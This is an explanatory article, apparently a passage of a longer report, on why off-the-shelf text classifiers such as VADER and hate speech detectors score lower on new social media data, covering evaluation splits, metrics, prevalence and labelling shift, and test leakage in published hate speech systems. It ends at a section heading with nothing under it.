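# Why off-the-shelf text classifiers lose accuracy on new social media data

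## How a classifier gets its accuracy figure and why the figure may not carry over

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative in tone, hateful or not hateful, or written by a person or by a machine. An off-the-shelf classifier is one that somebody else has built. Users download it, or pay for access over the internet, and run it on posts they have collected without retraining it. It normally comes with a reported performance score, which its makers measured on data they chose. Outsiders who collect and label new social media posts and run the same classifier on them often get a lower score, sometimes far lower.

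The simplest kind of classifier is a lexicon, a list of words with a weight for each. The program adds up the weights of the words it finds in a post and compares the total with a cut-off. Newer classifiers are language models that their makers have trained further on labelled examples. Some are commercial services, whose customers send in text and get back a number without seeing the model or its data. *Modular Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Card and Jurafsky, 2022) distinguishes "model producers" from "model consumers". The producers hold the training data and often cannot share it, for privacy, copyright or business reasons. The consumers have new texts but seldom have the money to label many of them, so the reported score may be their main evidence of how accurate the classifier is.

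Publishers and platforms use classifiers to sort comments. According to *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, by Google's Jigsaw unit, more than 1,000 partners have used its comment-scoring service, Perspective API, in 18 languages and almost two billion times a day. Jigsaw also says the service let the New York Times triple the number of articles open to comments. Rajadesingan's *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation*, an outside study of the newspaper's change, also found more articles with comment sections, though the increase was smaller for contentious social issues. Social scientists run similar classifiers, for sentiment or toxicity, over large bodies of posts and treat the output as data, so errors in the classifier become errors in their findings.

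### From a pile of posts to a score

Most makers of text classifiers collect posts, write labelling guidelines that tell human annotators which posts belong to which class, and ask several annotators to label each post. They then train the classifier on one part of the labelled posts and test it on another.

Antypas, Ushio and colleagues (2023) made many decisions in building the hate speech test for *SUPERTWEETEVAL*, a collection of twelve Twitter tests. They began with 39,565 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter that another team had gathered, and kept only the tweets. A tweet got a label if at least two of its five annotators agreed on it. They didn't require a majority because they wanted to keep the complicated cases that turn up in real use. They threw out the few tweets that ended up with more than one label. That left 7,168 tweets, which they split into 5,019 for training, 716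 for validation (choosing settings during development) and 1,433 for the test. These choices are reasonable, but different ones would have led to a different accuracy figure.

Some reported accuracy scores do not come from a test set. A free sentiment classifier on the model-sharing site Hugging Face has an accuracy of 91.3%, according to its documentation page, *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*. Its developers measured this on the "dev set" of a collection of film-review sentences, the part that developers usually consult while they are still adjusting a model. The same page warns that for sentences like "This film was filmed in COUNTRY", the probability of a positive label changes radically with the country, which readers could not infer from the accuracy figure.

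The makers of a classifier usually choose at random which posts to train it on and which to test it on. A large model can memorise its training posts, so its score on them is no guide to its score on other posts. If the makers draw the test posts at random from the same collection and don't use them until the end, the test score is on average the score the classifier would get on more posts from the same source, labelled by the same annotators under the same guidelines. The score still varies a little by chance. With 1,433 test tweets and an accuracy of 90%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points either way.

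That margin covers only chance in which posts were held out for testing. The test doesn't show how accuracy would change if something the training and test posts share were different, such as the platform, the months of collection, the search terms, the guidelines, the annotators or the share of hateful posts. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) write in *Model validation in machine learning* that the estimate is meaningful only if the held-out data reasonably represent the population on which people will use the model. The test data must therefore differ from the training data in the same ways as the data the classifier will meet in use. In one of their medical examples, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent cases for a claim about new patients. Likewise, 600 tweets from 30 accounts count as 30 cases if the classifier will be used on new accounts.

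*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared random splits with new samples from similar sources on seven language tasks, and the random splits gave higher estimates of performance on all seven. The paper measured the share of a random guesser's errors that each system removed. For predicting emojis in tweets, this was 12.5% on random splits and 9.1% on tweets from the next day. For detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, it was about 80% on random splits and 45% on sentences from a different collection of books. One reason, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), is that random assignment puts sentences from the same document in both the training and test sets.

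Zhang and Li (2022), in *Time Will Change Things*, looked at longer gaps. They trained BERT, a widely used language model, to label the stance of tweets about COVID-19, using only the earliest 40% of a collection that ran from February to August 2020. Its accuracy was 90.2% on randomly held-out tweets from that early period, but 78.4% on the last of four later periods, when discussion had moved from masks and lockdowns towards Donald Trump. Accuracy at predicting a tweet's hashtag fell from 77.1% to 64.9%. Zhang and Li conclude that the passage of time may hurt social media classification universally, but their figures don't support so broad a claim. Fake news detection stayed flat (62.9% at the start, 63.6% at the end), and hate speech detection rose from 67.9% to 78.3% before falling to 61.2%.

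### What the different scores measure

Comparing a reported score with a new one requires knowing which metric it uses. Suppose a test set has 10,000 posts, half of them hateful. The hateful posts are called "positives" because they are what the classifier is meant to detect. The classifier correctly flags 4,500 of the 5,000 hateful posts and mistakenly flags 250 of the 5,000 harmless ones.

Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, here 4,500 of 5,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of the other posts that it flags, 250 of 5,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, 4,500 of 4,750, or 94.7%. Accuracy is the share of all posts on which the classifier and the human labels agree, 9,250 of 10,000, or 92.5%.

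F1 combines precision and recall for one class through their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two numbers, so high recall cannot fully make up for poor precision. Here F1 is 0.92. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a class with few posts counts as much as one with many. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an artificial example in which a classifier sorts 1,000 cases into three classes with an accuracy of 0.89. Its macro-F1 is only 0.71, because its F1 on the smallest class, with 50 cases, is 0.44.

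All of these numbers depend on a threshold. Most classifiers give each post a score, often between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the score above which a post counts as hateful. In another of their examples, where one case in ten was positive, Baygin and colleagues applied several thresholds to the same set of scores. Lowering the threshold from 0.568 to 0.280 raised recall from 78% to 95% but reduced precision from 70% to 35%.

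Two other measures don't require choosing a threshold. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen post from the class scores higher than a randomly chosen post from outside it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. For random scores, it roughly equals the prevalence, the share of posts that truly belong to the class. An average precision of 0.35 is therefore poor if half the posts in the test set are hateful, but respectable if only one in a hundred is.

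### Three ways in which new posts can differ

A fresh corpus is a set of posts that people other than the classifier's makers collected and labelled, and that was not used to build the classifier. It can differ from the makers' data in three ways.

Text shift is a change in what the posts are like while the labelling rule stays the same. Suppose somebody trains a hate speech classifier on tweets about politics and runs it on a gaming forum. "You lot absolutely murdered us last night, well played" is harmless under the labelling rule, but the classifier may flag it if "murdered" appeared mostly in hateful tweets. More ordinary changes also count. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) mentions Twitter's decision in 2017 to double the maximum length of a tweet.

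When a classifier's accuracy drops sharply on a new source, part of the reason may be that the new texts are harder to classify. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of computer-generated library texts in 21 classes, tests this. A simple classifier trained on *SHELF* reached a macro-F1 of 0.88 on held-out *SHELF* texts and 0.32 on passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books. A classifier trained on Gutenberg itself reached only 0.51 on Gutenberg passages, so they were harder to classify even without a change of source.

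Labelling shift is a change in the label that the same post would receive. The post "Nobody over seventy should be allowed to vote" is not hateful under guidelines that define hate speech as an attack on race, religion or sexuality, but it may be under guidelines that add age. If the two sets of guidelines disagree, a classifier's single answer will be wrong under one of them. The label can also change while the written definition stays the same. Under the two-of-five rule of Antypas and colleagues, a tweet with two votes for a hate label gets that label, but under a majority rule it would not. Different annotators can also change the label. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports a survey of 17,280 people in which LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had personally experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment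 as toxic.

Prevalence shift is a change in the share of posts that belong to a class, while the posts within each class look the same as before. For example, a research team might build a set of 5,000 hateful and 5,000 harmless posts, while only one in a hundred posts on the platform that runs the classifier is hateful. At that rate, annotators would have to read about 500,000 random posts to find 5,000 hateful ones, so dataset makers often search by keyword instead. This raises the prevalence but also changes which hateful posts get into the set.

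The research literature has other names for these shifts, defined in terms of a post's text, x, and its label, y. Under the definitions in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), text shift is "covariate shift", where P(x), the distribution of texts, changes but P(y|x), the chance of each label given the text, does not. Prevalence shift is "prior probability shift", where P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. Labelling shift falls under "concept shift", where the relation between text and label changes. González and colleagues note that several authors use "label shift" for a change in prevalence, which is unrelated to annotators or guidelines.

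Data are out-of-distribution when their texts or labelling rule differ from those of the data the classifier's makers used. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that shifts in both the texts and their relation to the labels were rarer than shifts of a single kind, and considered them impossible to solve. Retests on social media probably usually involve both changes, because outside testers choose another platform or year, write their own guidelines, hire their own annotators and accept whatever share of positives they find.

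### One classifier, three prevalences

Prevalence shift is the easiest of these to underestimate, because it can ruin a score while the classifier performs exactly as before on each class. The arithmetic takes one formula, which Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, call textbook material that people almost never check from end to end. With π for the prevalence and FPR for the false positive rate:

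precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

If 1% of 10,000 posts are hateful, the classifier from before, with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, flags 90 of the 100 hateful posts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged posts are hateful, so precision is 15.4%. The table adds a middle case with 10% hateful posts.

| Share of hateful posts | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | F1 | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
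|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 94.7% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 92.5% |
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 66.7% | 0.77 | 0.87 | 94.5% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 15.4% | 0.26 | 0.62 | 95.0% |

In every row, the classifier catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. But its F1 falls from 0.92 to 0.26, while its accuracy rises from 92.5% to 95.0%. Accuracy is an average over all posts, so it moves closer to 95%, the classifier's accuracy on harmless posts, as their share grows. A program that never flags anything would have an even higher accuracy, 99%.

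Macro-F1 falls less than F1 because it also averages in the classifier's F1 on the harmless class, which is 0.97 in the last row. It still falls because the F1 of each class depends on the prevalence, as *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out. AUC does not change. When Baygin and colleagues cut the share of positives from 50% to 1% and kept the scores within each class the same, AUC stayed at 0.866 while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. Two teams could therefore test the same classifier and correctly report either no drop or a large one, depending on which metric they used.

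To get back to 94.7% precision at 1% prevalence with the same recall, the classifier could raise only five false alarms among the 9,900 harmless posts. Its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, a hundredth of its current value. A test set with half its posts positive is poorly suited to measuring whether it meets that requirement. If the set had 5,000 harmless posts, an adequate classifier would raise two or three false alarms and a useless one would raise 250, but their precision would differ by only about five percentage points (99.9% against 94.7%).

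Huang and colleagues encountered this problem in financial data. Their detector searched stock-index futures prices for the jumps that follow economic announcements, and they checked its results against official calendars. On the Federal Reserve's meeting days, when every candidate date was real, its precision was 100%. On first Fridays of the month, 82% of which were real, it was 91%. On a third list, where about one date in ten was real, it was 18.3%. Averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5% for the third list. The formula gives 17.7%, but only if it uses the detector's recall on that list. Huang and colleagues hold that recall and the false positive rate carry over from one pool of candidates to another and that precision does not. Their own results support this only in part, because recall fell from 90% on the Fed's meeting days to roughly two thirds on the third list.

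The next seven cases range from a 2014 sentiment tool to the language models of 2026. Each covers the score the developers reported, the data they tested on, how outside researchers built a new test, how far the score fell, and why.

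## VADER and other sentiment tools: a score of 0.96 on tweets and what later tests found

VADER is a free sentiment tool for social media that uses a lexicon and a few rules to label posts as positive, negative or neutral. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) reported that it reached an F1 of 0.96 on tweets, compared with 0.84 for individual human raters. Researchers still quoted the 0.96 in a September 2026 paper about Reddit posts.

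### How VADER scores a post

Hutto and Gilbert began with more than 9,000 words, emoticons, slang terms and acronyms such as LOL. Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for small tasks, rated each one from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). The workers first had to pass a reading test and a training session. Hutto and Gilbert then removed entries that had an average rating of zero or on which the raters disagreed widely, which left just over 7,500. "Good" has a weight of 1.9, "great" 3.1, "horrible" −2.5 and a frowning emoticon −2.2.

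Five rules then adjust the weights. Two experts found these rules by reading 800 strongly worded tweets and noting what made the sentiment stronger or weaker. For three of the rules, Hutto and Gilbert measured the effect by writing variants of 30 tweets and having 30 workers rate them. Putting a sentiment word in capitals made a tweet 0.733 points stronger on average. An intensifier such as "extremely" added 0.293. One exclamation mark added 0.291, and the second and third added a little over 0.2 each. If a post contains "but", VADER halves the sentiment before it and increases the sentiment after it by half. For negation, VADER checks the three words before each rated word, which catches nearly 90% of the cases where a "not" or "isn't" reverses the meaning.

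VADER classifies the invented post "The hotel was good but the breakfast was HORRIBLE!" as negative. Its word list gives 1.9 for "good" and −2.5 for "horrible", and the capitals lower the second score to −3.23. The "but" then lowers 1.9 to 0.95 and −3.23 to −4.85, for a total of −3.90, and the exclamation mark lowers the total to −4.19. VADER rescales totals to lie between −1 and 1. It counts anything below −0.05 as negative, anything above 0.05 as positive and the rest as neutral.

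A guest who writes "An hour for two eggs" is also complaining, but the post contains no rated words, so it would score zero and count as neutral.

### Where the 0.96 came from

The test set had 4,000 tweets from Twitter's public timeline and 200 that Hutto and Gilbert wrote to test the rules. Twenty Mechanical Turk workers rated the tweets' sentiment, and their average rating was the reference. The 0.84 for humans is the score of individual raters against that average.

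This comparison probably overstates VADER's advantage over individual raters. Hutto and Gilbert applied the cut-offs of ±0.05 to "all normalized sentiment scores", which seems to include the human ones. If five raters give a tweet a 1 and the other fifteen give it a 0, the average is 0.25, or about 0.06 after dividing by four to fit the scale. The reference label is then "positive", and the fifteen people who thought the tweet was neutral are all counted as wrong. They had to choose whole numbers, so they couldn't rate a tweet as very slightly positive, as VADER can. VADER shows no advantage in correlation with the average rating, a measure that needs no cut-offs. Its correlation was 0.881, compared with 0.888 for individual raters. There is good evidence that VADER did about as well as one person on these tweets, but not that it did better.

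The test also involved very little labelling shift. People from the same workforce rated both the words and the tweets, with the same screening, training and scale. Those rating words were told to pick the score that "most other people" would choose, because this made the ratings more uniform. Someone who runs VADER on posts labelled by other people under other guidelines has none of these advantages.

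VADER's score of 0.96 is far above other results in the field. Hutto and Gilbert themselves put the usual accuracy for three classes on social media text at around 60%. In a 2018 review, Zimbra, Abbasi and colleagues still found that the accuracies reported for leading Twitter sentiment systems were often below 70%. The most likely reason a word list scored so far above trained systems is that its test was easier.

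VADER's score of 0.96 applies only to tweets, but Hutto and Gilbert also tested it on 10,605 snippets of film reviews, 3,708 of product reviews and 5,190 of New York Times opinion pieces. They report that VADER carried over to other kinds of text better than rival tools did, and that on three of the four kinds it did at least as well as machine-learning models trained on that kind.

### Tests on other people's data

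Around the time VADER came out, outside researchers Abbasi, Hassan and Dhar tested 20 free and commercial tools on five datasets in *Benchmarking Twitter Sentiment Analysis Tools*, because it was unclear how well any of them worked. Two years after VADER, *SentiBench* (Ribeiro, Araújo and colleagues, 2016) compared 24 methods on 18 labelled datasets. Its main result was that a method's performance varied a great deal from one data source to another, so a good result on one source is weak evidence of how well the method will work on the next.

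Software developers' posts are good for testing how sentiment tools perform on new data, because several teams have labelled posts from sites where developers talk. In *On the Limitations of Combining Sentiment Analysis Tools in a Cross-Platform Setting*, Obaidi, Holm and colleagues (2025) used five labelled datasets to test three trainable tools. Three of the datasets came from GitHub (where developers share code), Jira (where they track bugs) and Stack Overflow (where they ask questions). The fourth, called API, holds Stack Overflow sentences about programming interfaces, and the fifth holds reviews of mobile apps. They trained each tool on one dataset and tested it either on held-out posts from the same dataset or on a different one.

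| Test data | Accuracy of always giving the commonest label | Trained on the same data (vote of three tools) | Trained on other data: best single tool | Trained on other data: worst single tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 42% | 93% | 79% | 63% |
| Jira | 77% | 89% | 79% | 73% |
| Stack Overflow | 38% | 90% | 85% | 67% |
| API | 69% | 91% | 74% | 70% |
| App reviews | 55% | 88% | 77% | 25% |

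The drops look more serious when compared with the second column, which follows from the make-up of each dataset. On Jira posts, 77% of which are neutral, the best tool from elsewhere was right 79% of the time. A program that answered "neutral" to everything would have been right 77% of the time. On the API sentences, the gap was about five points. The tool that scored 25% on app reviews had been trained on Jira posts, which were mostly neutral, while only 7% of the app reviews were.

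One comparison suggests that these losses come partly from how the posts were labelled, not only from differences between platforms. A tool trained on the API sentences got 73% on other Stack Overflow posts, even though the API sentences also come from Stack Overflow. The same tool got 85% on those posts when it was trained on GitHub posts instead. The GitHub and Stack Overflow sets share a labelling scheme, in which annotators first chose an emotion and then converted it to positive, negative or neutral, while the API annotators followed no emotion model. Obaidi and colleagues suspect that such differences in labelling matter, though the GitHub set is also bigger and has a more even mix of classes.

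A majority vote among tools trained on different platforms mostly failed to prevent the loss of accuracy on new data, though the researchers had hoped it would. In 20 runs on unfamiliar data, the vote outperformed all three of its member tools only twice. A tool that does badly makes the vote less accurate, and nobody can tell which tool that is without labelled posts.

Unlike those tools, word lists in the style of VADER need no training. *Towards Trustworthy Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering* (Obaidi, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) included two of them in a test of 14 tools on ten developer datasets. The accuracy of SentiStrength, a general-purpose list, ranged from 52% on two GitHub sets to 76% on a Stack Overflow set. SentiStrength-SE, a version adapted to software talk, ranged from 59% to 83%, with its best result on a set of Jira comments that its makers had published.

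SetFit, a language model, was the strongest tool overall. The researchers retrained it on each dataset before testing it, but it still scored 94% on one GitHub dataset and 74% on another, so some of these datasets are harder than others or have less consistent labels.

### The ceiling set by human disagreement

Human labels are less consistent than most users of these tools would guess. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) examines more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages. Native speakers labelled the tweets as negative, neutral or positive, except in English, where not all the annotators were native speakers. About 15% of the tweets were labelled twice, either by the same annotator or by a different one.

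Two people who labelled the same English tweet chose the same label 67.5% of the time, and one person who labelled the same tweet twice chose the same label 78.2% of the time. The classifier that Mozetič and colleagues trained on these tweets agreed with the human labels on 63.9% of them, only 3.6 percentage points below the agreement between two people.

Their preferred measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

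alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the version used here, confusing positive with negative counts four times as much as confusing either with neutral. For English, alpha was 0.613 between annotators and 0.516 between the classifier and the labels.

Mozetič and colleagues argue that agreement between annotators is roughly the upper limit for a classifier. Their best example is the Polish tweets, where the classifier's alpha rose with more labelled tweets, reached 0.536 at 150,000, and then stopped rising, just short of the annotators' alpha of 0.571. In English, a gap remained between the classifier and the annotators, and Mozetič and colleagues expected more training data to help.

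A classifier can exceed this limit, though. On tweets about the stock market, the classifier's alpha was 0.475 and the annotators' was 0.438. On German tweets, the classifier's was 0.425 and the annotators' was 0.344. Mozetič and colleagues regard agreement below 0.4 as too low to serve as a guide, which applies to the German tweets but not the stock market ones.

A classifier can match human labels more often than two people agree with each other. Suppose there are two labels, and every annotator independently gives the majority's view on 80% of tweets. Two annotators then agree on 68% of tweets (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A classifier that always gave the majority's view would match a single annotator 80% of the time, and would score 100% if the reference were the majority label. The highest possible score therefore depends on how many people labeled each tweet. VADER was scored against the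 average of 20 raters, so it could score higher than individual humans. The English labels from Mozetič and colleagues each came from one or two people, and on labels that noisy, a score of 0.96 would be a reason to look for a mistake.

Disagreement among human annotators doesn't explain every low score either. Mozetič and colleagues ran their general English classifier, trained on about 87,000 tweets, on tweets about the environment that other annotators had labelled for an earlier project. Its alpha fell from 0.516 to 0.243. The annotators of the environmental tweets had an alpha of 0.510 among themselves, so a much higher score was possible, and a classifier trained on just 20,000 environmental tweets reached 0.397.

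The general classifier did have higher accuracy, at 60.4% against 55.6%. But about 60% of the environmental tweets were neutral, so labeling every tweet "neutral" would have been about as accurate.

In their Portuguese data, one person labelled every tweet, so a change of annotator can't explain the drop in performance. The classifier's alpha had reached 0.394 after 50,000 tweets. In November 2013, the Portuguese government approved new austerity measures, and many people posted angry tweets about them. Performance fell sharply, and the classifier needed roughly another 100,000 labelled tweets to recover. An off-the-shelf tool doesn't get extra labelled tweets like these unless its maker supplies an update.

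### Three tools on the same Reddit posts

Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026), in *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, show how researchers use these tools today. The corpus contains 527 million Reddit posts from 2007 to 2023 that touch on race, sexuality, age, disability, body weight or skin tone. They labeled the posts' sentiment with three off-the-shelf tools: VADER, TextBlob (another word list) and Stanza (a neural network). As evidence of quality, they list the scores published by the tools' developers and report how well the tools agree with one another on a sample of 60,551 posts. They do not report how accurately the tools match human sentiment labels on Reddit posts.

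| Tool | Makers' test data | Makers' score | Share of the ISAAC sample labelled negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 4,000 tweets | F1 of 0.96 | 35.1% |
| TextBlob | Film reviews | About 75% accuracy | 20.3% |
| Stanza | Film-review sentences | 70.0% accuracy | 64.0% |

None of these scores comes from Reddit, and they aren't comparable with one another because the test data and metrics differ. The last column is more informative. Depending on the tool, a researcher could conclude that a fifth, a third or nearly two thirds of this discussion is negative. Hemmatian and colleagues warn that different tools can produce opposite results on the same data, and they publish each tool's output separately so that users can compare them.

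Even without human labels, disagreement this large shows that the tools can't all be accurate. Stanza labels 64.0% of the posts as negative and TextBlob 20.3%, so they must disagree on at least 43.7% of posts. If each post either is or isn't negative, one of the two is wrong every time they disagree. At least one of them therefore mislabels 21.9% of the posts or more, but the figures don't show which. VADER could still be right about 96% of these posts if the true share of negative ones were between about 31% and 39%. In that case, Stanza would be wrong about at least a quarter of the posts.

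Agreement between two tools doesn't show that they are right, because both could be making the same mistakes. VADER and TextBlob agreed with each other more than either did with Stanza, but both rely on lists of weighted words and are likely to score "Oh great, another update" as positive, so they are a poor check on each other. A good check needs tools that fail in different ways or, better, people who read some of the posts.

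Still, low agreement among tools is a useful warning that they may be inaccurate. Obaidi, Holm and colleagues ran cross-platform tests on data with human labels, and agreement among the tools fell along with their accuracy. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was between 0.68 and 0.84 when the tools worked on the data they had trained on, and between 0.14 and 0.42 in the first experiment on unfamiliar data.

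For the average of the three sentiment tools, Hemmatian and colleagues report a reliability of 0.63, on a scale where 1 means that the tools are perfectly consistent. They describe this as in line with human annotators, whose agreement on social media sentiment is often around 0.6, and cite Mozetič and colleagues. But the human figure is for single annotators and the 0.63 is for an average of three tools, and averaging raises reliability. By the usual conversion, the Spearman-Brown formula, 0.63 for an average of three corresponds to about 0.36 for one tool:

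0.63 / (3 − 2 × 0.63) = 0.36

Even that number describes how consistent the tools are with one another, and says nothing about whether a human reader would agree with them.

The emotion labels in ISAAC are less reliable. Three more off-the-shelf models sorted posts into anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. Agreement between pairs of models was low, partly because one model labelled 83% of posts as neutral. Kappa ranged from 0.01 to 0.33, depending on the pair and the emotion. All three models chose the same label for about a quarter of posts.

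Noisy labels can still give useful averages if their errors cancel out. To look for outside evidence of this, Hemmatian and colleagues averaged the three sentiment scores for each year's posts about sexuality and compared the result with Gallup's yearly polls on same-sex marriage in the United States. The two series had a correlation of 0.71 over 17 years, but both rose over that period, and any two rising series will correlate. Their year-to-year changes had a correlation of −0.08.

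## Hate speech detectors with near-perfect scores, retested by Arango, Pérez and Poblete

VADER's score of 0.96 came from a genuine test, though probably an easy one. Two hate speech detectors from 2017 and 2018 scored almost as high, at 0.93 and 0.94, but testing mistakes had inflated their scores. In 2019, Arango, Pérez and Poblete reported the mistakes in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, having found them while trying to reuse the two systems. When they corrected the tests, macro-F1 fell below 0.80, and on tweets that another team had collected, it fell below 0.50.

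### The dataset and the two systems

Both systems were trained on one of the most popular datasets in the field, a set of tweets that Waseem and Hovy labelled for *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016). Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter over two months for 17 terms, including "feminazi", "islam terrorism" and "MKR", for the Australian cooking show My Kitchen Rules, whose female contestants attracted sexist comments. Of the 136,052 tweets they found, they labelled 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither. Their guidelines gave eleven grounds for calling a tweet offensive, from slurs to straw-man criticism of a minority. Their own classifier, which counted short runs of letters, reached an F1 of 0.74.

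A year later, Badjatiya, Gupta and colleagues (2017) reported an F1 of 0.93 on the same tweets in *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Tweets*. In their system, a neural network first learns from labelled tweets to represent each word as a list of 200 numbers, called an embedding. A set of decision trees then uses the average of a tweet's word embeddings to label the tweet racist, sexist or neither. The network alone had an F1 of 0.80, so the trees seemed to add 0.13.

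Agrawal and Awekar (2018) reported a score of 0.94 in *Deep Learning for Detecting Cyberbullying Across Multiple Social Media Platforms*. They used a similar network without the trees, and also ran it on comments from Wikipedia and from Formspring, a question-and-answer site for teenagers. Abusive posts were a minority in all three datasets, which biased the network towards the label "not bullying", so they put three copies of each abusive post in the data. F1 on racist tweets rose from 0.70–0.76 to 0.93–0.96, depending on the starting embeddings, and F1 on Formspring bullying rose from about 0.5 to 0.9.

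### How test tweets leaked into training

Leakage means that information about the test posts reaches a classifier before the test. Badjatiya and colleagues split the tweets into ten parts, trained the decision trees on nine and tested them on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. But they had trained the neural network on all ten parts, including the labels, as Arango and colleagues discovered from the code. If a word appeared only in one racist test tweet, the network could already have moved the word's embedding close to those of other words from racist tweets, giving the trees a strong hint about that tweet's label.

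Arango and colleagues reran the system, training both stages on only the nine training parts. Macro-F1 fell from 0.931 to 0.731. F1 fell from 0.940 to 0.702 on racist tweets, from 0.893 to 0.609 on sexist ones and from 0.961 to 0.881 on the rest. Weighting each class by its size, as Badjatiya and colleagues did, gives a corrected score of about 0.81. This is almost exactly what they had reported for the network alone, so the apparent gain from adding the trees disappeared.

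Other researchers had also encountered this problem. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, couldn't reproduce the gain from the trees and got a better score without them. Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* that the network had trained on the test tweets. There was also a clue in the original results, where embeddings that started from random numbers scored 0.93 with the trees, while ready-made embeddings from two billion other tweets scored 0.85. Badjatiya and colleagues had called a gap in this direction surprising. Mishra and colleagues attributed it to overfitting, meaning that the random embeddings had adapted too closely to the tweets in the dataset.

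In Agrawal and Awekar's system, the copying caused the leak. Their paper describes copying the abusive posts "in the training data", but their code copied the posts before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose there are three copies of every hateful tweet and 15% of the data goes into the test set. A hateful test tweet has no copy in the training data only if both of its other copies are also in the test set, which has a chance of about 0.15 × 0.15, or 2%. For the other 98%, the network had already trained on the same text with the same label.

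Arango and colleagues give a lower figure, 38%, which is the share of all hateful tweets that have copies in both the training and test sets. This understates the leak because most hateful tweets never appear in the test set.

When Arango and colleagues split the data first and copied only the training tweets, macro-F1 fell from 0.945 to 0.796. F1 fell from 0.954 to 0.750 on racist tweets and from 0.946 to 0.755 on sexist ones. Copying may still help, since Agrawal and Awekar had reported only 0.59 to 0.65 on sexist tweets without it. Arango and colleagues did not rerun the Formspring test, where copying had produced the largest gain.

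### A few people wrote most of the hateful tweets

Even a test without leaks can be too easy if the same people wrote the training and test posts. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, and Arango and colleagues both looked up who had written the tweets in the Waseem and Hovy dataset. The published counts differ:

| Source | Tweets in its copy | Authors of racist tweets | Authors of sexist tweets | Most prolific authors |
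|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 16,914 | 9 | 613 | Not given |
| Mishra and colleagues | 16,202 | 5 | 527 | Not given |
| Wiegand and colleagues | 16,165 | Not given | Not given | One wrote 99% of the racist tweets; two wrote over 70% of the sexist ones |
| Arango and colleagues | 14,949 | 8 | 491 | One wrote 96% of the racist tweets; another wrote 44% of the sexist ones |

Waseem and Hovy released the tweets' ID numbers and labels without the text, so later researchers had to download the tweets and couldn't get those that had since disappeared from Twitter. This explains why later copies are smaller, but not why Arango and colleagues found more people who wrote racist tweets than Mishra and colleagues had found in a larger copy. Elsewhere in their paper, Arango and colleagues also give the two shares as "more than 90%" and 40%, but the 44% in the table fits better with their statement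 that these two people wrote 65% of all the hateful tweets.

The classifiers' input did not include the authors' names, but people have favourite topics and turns of phrase that a classifier can learn. Arango and colleagues imagine a program that only recognises tweets by these two people. It labels one person's tweets racist, the other's sexist, and everything else harmless. They put its F1 at 0.87, but the shares in the table give a macro-F1 nearer 0.84, which is still higher than the corrected score of either real system.

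Mishra and colleagues built a classifier that used only who followed whom on Twitter and ignored the text of the tweets. Its F1 on sexist tweets was 0.71, compared with 0.72 for a classifier that used the text. They took this as a reason to add author information to hate speech detectors, which raised their best weighted F1 from 0.84 to 0.88. Wiegand and colleagues object that such gains come from an unusual dataset, since far more people write abusive tweets in reality than in the dataset.

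To stop the systems from benefiting in this way, Arango and colleagues split the dataset so that no user's tweets were in both the training and test sets. They did this in three ways and merged the racist and sexist tweets into one hateful class. Average macro-F1 was 0.439 for Badjatiya and colleagues' system and 0.349 for Agrawal and Awekar's, which detected only 3.5% of the hateful tweets.

These results don't prove that the systems had mostly been recognising authors, because the new splits changed other things as well. One person wrote nearly all the racist tweets, and that person was always in the training set, so the hateful tweets in the test set were almost all sexist. The share of hateful tweets in the test set also varied from 33% to 66%. Still, with so few racist tweets from anyone else, the dataset can't be used to test whether a classifier recognises other people's racism.

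Splits that ignore authorship can have a similar effect. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) reports lower accuracy on two other hate speech datasets when the data was split by clusters of similar posts instead of at random.

### The same systems on another team's tweets

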